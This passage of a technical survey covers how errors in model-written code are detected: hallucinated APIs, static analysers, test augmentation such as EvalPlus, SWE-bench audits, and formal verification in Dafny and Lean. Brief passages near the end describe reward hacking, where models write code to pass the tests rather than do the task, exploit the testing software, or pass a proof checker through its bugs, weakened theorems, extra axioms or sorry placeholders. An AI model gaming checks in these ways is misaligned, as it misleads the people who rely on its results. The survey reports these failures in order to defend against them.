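The last column is the paper's estimate of the upper limit for static analysis. It depends on the judgement of the people who read the code, though two of them labelled the same quarter of the cases and mostly agreed. The ODEX figure looks high. Miranda-Pena and colleagues attribute it to functions that return nothing, which a tool can easily detect. When they sorted the same cases by cause, only 49% of the ODEX cases fell into the two groups they considered feasible to detect.

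The ceiling also reflects faults in the benchmarks. In BigCodeBench, 45% of the supposed hallucinations arose while the tests were running. Some tests crashed while preparing their own data. Others required a type of result that the prompt didn't mention, or accepted only one of several valid approaches, such as reading a chart's title from one object when the program set it through another. No analysis of the generated code could find these faults, and in many of these cases the model invented nothing.

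### What escapes

Types that change as data moves through a program were the largest source of missed errors. In pandas, a library for tables of data, the type of a result can depend on how many columns the program selects. `df["price"]` gives a single column, which has a `to_list` method, while `df[["price", "tax"]]` gives a smaller table, which does not. To check `df[columns].to_list()`, an analyser has to determine whether `columns` holds one name or a list of names, which may be impossible when the value comes from a file or from the user.

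Data-science code also does much of its work in short unnamed functions that pandas applies to each row. Miranda-Pena and colleagues say that Mypy and Pyright skip the code inside these functions, which they consider a fixable problem. Skipping this code partly explains why the ceiling on DS-1000 is so far above what the tools achieved.

Incomplete stubs hide other errors. The following line asks pandas for a series of dates:

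```python
date_range = pd.date_range(start=start, end=end, format='%Y%m%d')
```

The function has no `format` argument, but its stub ends with `**kwargs`, which in Python means "any other named arguments". Mypy and Pyright therefore accept `format` and would accept any other invented name.

Some errors depend only on the data. A filter may leave a table with no rows, or a column may mix numbers and text. The types in the program are the same either way, so a static tool reports no error.

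### An argument that used to exist

To illustrate an imaginary feature, the paper shows a model drawing a stem plot, a chart with a vertical line for each value, with the Matplotlib library:

```python
plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)
```

`use_line_collection` was once a real Matplotlib argument. Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.3.0* records that its default became `True`, because drawing all the lines as one object was much faster. Cirq, a library for quantum computing, used the argument too. When pavoljuhas (2023) proposed changing those calls, a reviewer noted that Matplotlib had deprecated the argument in version 3.6.0. Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.8.0* then listed `use_line_collection=False` as no longer supported, so the argument had no remaining purpose.

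The model had therefore probably learned the line from working code. The call still counts as a hallucination under the earlier definition, which refers to the library version in use, but it is a case of version drift rather than an invented name. The line would work with an older version of Matplotlib, whereas no version of scikit-learn supports `punctuation_pattern`.

Other examples in the paper are of the same kind. `tf.Session()` was the normal way to run a program in the first version of TensorFlow. Another example imports `joblib` from scikit-learn, which used to include it. A fourth imports `numpy_indexed`, a real package that was not installed on the test machine. The paper's definition of a missing module explicitly includes modules that are absent from the environment, so its rates combine inventions, outdated knowledge and missing installations, which need different remedies.

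### Repair guided by warnings

Miranda-Pena and colleagues next asked o3-mini to repair the programs that had failed. They gave it the code and the error, either alone or with the analysis from Mypy or Pyright. For two of the four models, the table shows the percentage of all programs that ran, averaged over three rounds of repair.

| Programs written by | Benchmark | No repair | o3-mini alone | With Mypy | With Pyright |
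|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DS-1000 | 76.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4 | ODEX | 57.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | BigCodeBench | 79.6 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Granite 3B | DS-1000 | 33.6 | 56.3 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Granite 3B | ODEX | 46.3 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| Granite 3B | BigCodeBench | 61.0 | 77.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |

Repair made more programs run, but the improvement was rarely due to the static tools. On DS-1000 and BigCodeBench, o3-mini did better without them for all four models. The researchers suspect that the quality of the benchmarks explains this. Another possible reason is that many warnings were about the wrong thing, which could have led o3-mini to change code that was not at fault.

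The share of correct programs rose less. With Pyright, GPT-4's share went from 47.7% to 48.7% on DS-1000 and from 46.0% to 46.1% on BigCodeBench. The gain was large only on ODEX, where the share went from 35.2% to 43.2%.

Repair did not reliably remove imaginary features either. Guided repair lowered GPT-4's rate of imaginary features from 8.1% to about 2% on DS-1000, but the rate for its programs rose from 13.7% to about 16% on ODEX. On BigCodeBench, the rate fell only slightly with Pyright, from 36.6% to 34.5%. This understates the improvement because the BigCodeBench rate is a share of failures, and the number of failures had also fallen. As a share of all responses, it fell from about 7.5% to 6.8%.

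Repairing one error can expose another. If a program lacks an import and also calls an invented method, Python stops at the missing import. Once o3-mini adds the import, the program reaches the invented method, and the experiment records an imaginary feature that was there from the start. The repair can also introduce a new error. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of bug fixes written by models, lists references to nonexistent methods, types and variables among the ways a repair can go wrong.

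### Using the docstring grammar during decoding

The researchers also used their grammar to restrict Granite 3B as it wrote. The table shows the results without and with the grammar.

| Benchmark | Ran (%) | Passed the tests (%) | Imaginary features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 33.6 → 36.3 | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.4 → 8.0 |
| ODEX | 46.3 → 45.9 | 18.0 → 18.6 | 24.0 → 23.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 58.1 → 54.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 | 44.1 → 46.6 |

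The grammar clearly reduced imaginary features only on DS-1000, and the share of correct programs fell there too. The average time per response rose from 22 to 35 seconds.

The likely cause is an incomplete grammar, as with the TypeScript checker. When a docstring does not mention the function or argument that a problem needs, the grammar excludes the right answer. Miranda-Pena and colleagues add that a small model may be able to solve a problem in only one way, in which case a valid alternative in the grammar does not help.

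The stem plot shows how a constraint can remove an error without solving the task. When the grammar constrained its output, the model replaced `use_line_collection` with three valid arguments for styling the lines. But the prompt asked for a horizontal plot, which requires `orientation='horizontal'`, and neither version included it.

### Asking the installed library

Docstrings and stubs can describe a library incorrectly. A more direct method is to load the library and list what it contains. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this and also repairs the code, using fixed rules and no language model.

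The tool parses the generated program into a syntax tree and collects its imports and function calls. It then imports each library, records its version and the names of its public functions, and looks up every call in that list of names. If a name is missing, the tool substitutes the real name that differs by the fewest characters, for example changing `pd.read_exel` to `pd.read_excel`. It also adds forgotten imports and applies a few rules about meaning, such as not opening a `.csv` file with the function for Excel files. The tool never runs the generated program, but importing a library runs that library's code, so the method would be unsafe if an attacker had registered a package under a name the model invented.

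Khati and colleagues tested the tool on 200 short Python programs obtained from GPT-5 and selected by hand. Of the 161 faulty programs, the tool detected 141 and corrected 124. It flagged none of the 39 programs without faults, and it processed all 200 in less than 0.2 seconds. It handled 47 of the 48 missing imports. Of the 110 programs with wrong function names, it detected 93 and corrected 77.

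These results are better than those of Mypy and Pyright, but the test was much easier. It covered five popular libraries, and the researchers chose the kinds of faults the tool was designed to find. Many were spelling mistakes, which are easy to reverse. Even so, some plausible repairs were wrong. For instance, the tool changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task required `np.mean`. An invention such as `requests.get_json(url)` would be harder to repair. Replacing `get_json` with `get` gives a real function, but it returns a response object instead of the decoded document the following lines need. With only 39 sound programs in the test, the true rate of false alarms could be several percent.

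A warning that a name is missing is strong evidence of a fault when the checker has a full record of the installed version and can identify which object the name belongs to. The Android checker of Tileria and colleagues used such a record and raised no false alarms. Such a warning can still be wrong in Python, because libraries can create functions while a program runs. The AWS library creates its cloud operations this way, so a stub generated from its source code alone would omit `get_item`, which does exist. General warnings from Mypy or Pyright are weaker evidence because some of them flag code that works.

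The absence of a warning is weak evidence that the code works. Among the failures that Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined, Mypy and Pyright together gave no warning for 43% from DS-1000, 77% from BigCodeBench and 81% from ODEX.

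## Code that runs but does the wrong thing: tests and proofs

A program that calls only real functions can still compute the wrong result. Static analysers compare a program with its libraries, not with what the user wanted. Programmers mostly look for such faults with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it needs a precise statement of what the program should do, and that statement can be wrong.

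### What a passing test shows

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tried and exposes any invented call on the lines that execute. It gives no direct evidence about other inputs or lines.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function equivalent to this one:

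```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first three tests in the table are from HumanEval, and the fourth is one that Liu and colleagues added.

| Inputs | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
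| `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The function sorts the shared elements, but its last line converts them to a set and back to a list, which can lose the order. Python's standard interpreter stores a small set in eight slots and normally places a whole number by its remainder after division by 8. So 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. Every test runs every line of the function, so tests can miss a fault even when they run all the code.

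Testing every possible input is rarely practical. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

### EvalPlus: more tests for the same problems

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For HumanEval, it worked in four steps:

1. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and some of the existing tests, and wrote about 30 inputs meant to cover difficult cases.
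2. A program made about 1,000 more inputs by changing these slightly, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. EvalPlus discarded inputs that the problem does not allow, such as a negative number where the task requires a positive one.
4. It ran the reference solution and the model's program on each remaining input, and counted a program as wrong if the results differed.

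This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by each of six of the 26 models, using greedy decoding to generate one program per problem.

| Model | Original tests | With the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
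| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 | 29.3 |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 solutions that passed the original tests was wrong. WizardCoder and Phind, which had scored no better than ChatGPT on those tests, moved ahead of it on the larger set.

The comparison depends on a correct reference solution, but Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164. One, which checks dates, rejected December 31, 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed this. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

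Most of the extra tests were redundant. A selection of about 16 per problem lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, almost as low as all 764 did. The most useful tests were the ones that had exposed errors in other models' programs. A selection that merely executed the same branches of the code as the full set left GPT-4's score at 86.0%.

### Audits of tests from real projects

SWE-bench applies the same idea to real software. Each task comes from a reported issue that developers have since fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which check both that it fixes the issue and that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed in 2024.

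The benchmark runs only the test files that changed along with the real fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that these files may not cover everything a patch can affect. The study audited 877 passing patches from three systems. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), running all of the projects' own tests showed that 68 of these patches were wrong. The researchers also generated tests to find inputs on which a patch and the real fix behave differently. These tests flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the projects' own tests had not caught.

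A patch that behaves differently from the real fix is not always wrong, because the issue may leave open what should happen on the input in question, or the real fix may have changed something by accident. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) audited a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write a test that the real fix would pass and the patch would fail. Patches for only 58.2% of the tasks survived, a drop of 26.8 percentage points, so nearly a third of the passing patches failed the audit. (The paper reports about a quarter because it counts failures as a share of all 500 tasks.) The audit treats the real fix as the standard,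 so some of the patches that failed may differ from it harmlessly.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

People who maintain a project judge more than its tests do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches as they would in their normal work. The results are in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.)

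The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches came from models.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

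Not all of these patches did the wrong thing. Maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. All five models are now at least a year old, and newer ones might do better.

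### Tests that reject correct code, and code written for the tests

Tests can also fail a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails at the import.

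Of 27 issues, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with the result of OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. For the same reason, the audit could find few tests that were too easy to pass.

A model that saw the real fix during training has an advantage with hidden names such as `get_annotation`. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken. Tests that accept incomplete fixes were the main problem in 4% to 9% of all tasks, depending on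 who did the review.

Some programs pass because their author, human or model, wrote them to satisfy the tests and not the task. A version of `common` that recognised the three HumanEval inputs and returned three stored answers would pass every original test but be useless. Hiding the tests prevents this trick, but a model can still make a superficial change that happens to pass them. The problem is worse if developers use tests as rewards in training. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues warn that such rewards can teach agents to exploit the testing software instead of writing the intended program (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026).

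### Why no procedure can check every program

Better tests find more faults, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is correct. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

No checker can always tell whether a program returns the sorted shared elements of two lists. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program P eventually stops. We could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then correctly finds the sorted shared elements. The new program returns the right result if P stops and runs forever if P does, so checking it would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

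Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it parses. Type checkers also check the text, which avoids the problem but means they reject some programs that would have run without error.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. If the last line of `common` were `return shared`, a proof of correctness would be short, because the second line collects exactly the shared elements without repeats and the third sorts them. Checking such a proof is mechanical and always ends, because the checker only has to confirm each step. Finding the proof is harder, and a search can fail even when the program is correct. Verification can be sound, but it cannot also be complete for all programs.

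### A specification, a program and a proof

Verified code consists of a program, a specification that states in a formal language what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The following example finds the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification.

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
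  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line limits the method to non-empty lists. The two `ensures` lines specify that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than it.

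The proof depends mainly on the `invariant` lines, which state facts that must hold every time the program reaches the top of the loop. At first, `k` is 1 and `m` is the first element, so the facts hold for a list of one. Each round looks at one more element and keeps the facts true. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the last two invariants become the two promises.

Dafny converts these steps into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove or disprove them automatically. If someone changed `>` to `<` in the loop, the solver could no longer show that the facts stay true, and Dafny would reject the program. Verus works similarly for Rust programs.

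In Lean, a language used for both mathematics and programming, the author usually has to supply more of the proof than with an SMT solver. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. An SMT solver saves the author work, but it can run out of time on a true statement.

All three systems check names and types before proofs, so they reject a call to an undefined function. They also check much more than the type constraints did in the TypeScript experiments. Those constraints would have accepted a version of `Largest` that always returned zero.

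### Success rates since 2025

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, which the paper calls vericoding. In one task, the model receives rules for two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, and must write a function that adds them and a proof that the sum is always right.

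The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of nine models from 2025 solved. Each model usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after a failure, as in the compile-and-repair loop.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2 |
| Verus | 30.9 (GPT-5) | 44.3 |
| Lean | 17.9 (GPT-5) | 26.8 |

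The paper's headline rates are in the last column, and no single model reached them. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean was hardest because models had mostly learned to use it for mathematics. Also, a person working in Lean can always see what remains to be proved, while the models received this information only after each attempt.

These scores are now out of date. In February, *AlgoVeri* (2026) still reported success rates of only 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean on 77 classical algorithms. By October, Ganguly and colleagues' system EasyProver had settled all 77 AlgoVeri problems in Lean. It also settled all 189 tasks in Verina, another benchmark of verified code, and 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, which comes from industrial software.

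EasyProver uses Claude Fable 5 without further training. One agent divides a proof into parts and gives them to other agents, which can divide them again. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. The comparison with AlgoVeri's earlier 7.8% is not exact, because EasyProver received the finished programs and only had to write the proofs. A problem also counted as settled if EasyProver proved that the program did not meet the specification, as it did for nine of the NTP4VC tasks.

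Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test from programming-contest problems. A model wrote solutions in Rust, and a tool translated them into Lean. The translations keep details of real code, such as the maximum value of a 32-bit number, so a proof about a program that adds numbers may have to show that the sum never exceeds that maximum. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Its rate was 66.7% for easy problems and 37.6% for hard ones. The statements it did not prove may be false, or true but hard to prove.

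Writing both the program and its proof is harder still. *AxDafny* (June 2026) reported verified solutions for 28.0% of a set of hard contest problems. Partial success at such tasks is hard to interpret, because a missing proof can mean that the program is wrong. For this reason, *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole verified projects in Lean, counts only fully solved projects.

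Some recent projects are much larger than any benchmark task. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. Its first version took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert, now about 149,000 lines, from the proof system Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Models have improved just as fast at writing machine-checked proofs in mathematics, and four had reached 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) by the end of October.

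### When the specification is wrong or too weak

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If `Largest` lost its second `ensures` line, a program that returned the largest number plus one would also pass. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. *CompCert4Lean* warns that Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement that an agent has mistranslated.

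Ma and colleagues studied this problem on real software by writing formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns Matplotlib, which cut off part of a histogram because it computed the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by returning an enormous box.

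The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests when the model had different amounts of help. The ranges cover three verification systems.

| Help | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0 |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8 to 85.6 |
| The location of the fix | 88.2 |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0 to 96.2 |

A correct specification helped a lot, but one the model wrote itself did not help. In a separate test, only 56% of the model's specifications passed review by other language models. Most of those that failed described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix also had to change. Proving that a program meets such a specification gives no assurance about the omitted functions.

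Part of the gain from a correct specification may come from extra information, because the agents that wrote those specifications had seen the real fix and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for clues about the fix, but even a specification without such clues can include details that the original issue left unclear.

They also needed assumptions about the surrounding code, because the Matplotlib fix calls other functions and verifying them all would take too long. The proof relies on axioms, which are statements about those functions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean does not check axioms against the real library. If someone declared a function called `get_json` and wrote an axiom about what it returns, Lean would accept proofs that used it, even though Requests has no such function. Ma and colleagues therefore ran the real functions on many inputs to look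 for violations of the axioms, so the guarantee depends partly on testing.

The projects in SWE-bench are in Python, so in most cases Lean verifies a version of the fix written in Lean. Language models then judge whether the Python patch does the same thing, which leaves another gap because their judgment is not a proof.

### Bugs around verified programs

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on lean-zip, a program that compresses files. Ten AI agents had written it in Lean and proved parts of it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

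A Claude agent searched for faults by running lean-zip on more than 105 million generated inputs. To keep the agent from giving up early, the experimenter had removed all signs that the code was verified. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs:

- The part that reads archive files had no proofs. It trusts the size stated in the file, so a 156-byte archive that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.
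- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, adds 24 bytes to the size of each requested block of memory. If the request is close to the largest possible number, the sum wraps around to a tiny one. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program can write far more data than that into them.

The second bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A proof about a program assumes that the runtime works correctly, so no proof about lean-zip could have exposed the bug.

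A dispute over cryptographic software in February 2026 concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Even if that is right, people who install a library run all of it, so they need to know which parts the proofs cover.

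### Bugs in the proof checker

A bug in the checker can make a false theorem pass. On July 25, 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a site for security news, both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Three days later, people traced the result to a bug in the kernel.

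Lean's developers released a fix the same day. Their notice, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), explains that a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Nanoda, another checker, had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore helps only if an attacker cannot find a bug in it too.

An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk is greater when a model's reward depends on whether its proofs are accepted. Models can already help find such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), from six days earlier, credits a researcher who found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

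Simpler forms of cheating are easier to stop. A model can weaken the theorem, add a convenient axiom or leave a placeholder called `sorry` where the proof should be. EasyProver prevents the model from editing the theorem and rejects placeholders and any axiom not on an approved list. These rules would not have stopped the July exploit, which used no placeholder and no extra axioms. To remedy that bug, anyone with the files can run existing proofs through the corrected kernel.
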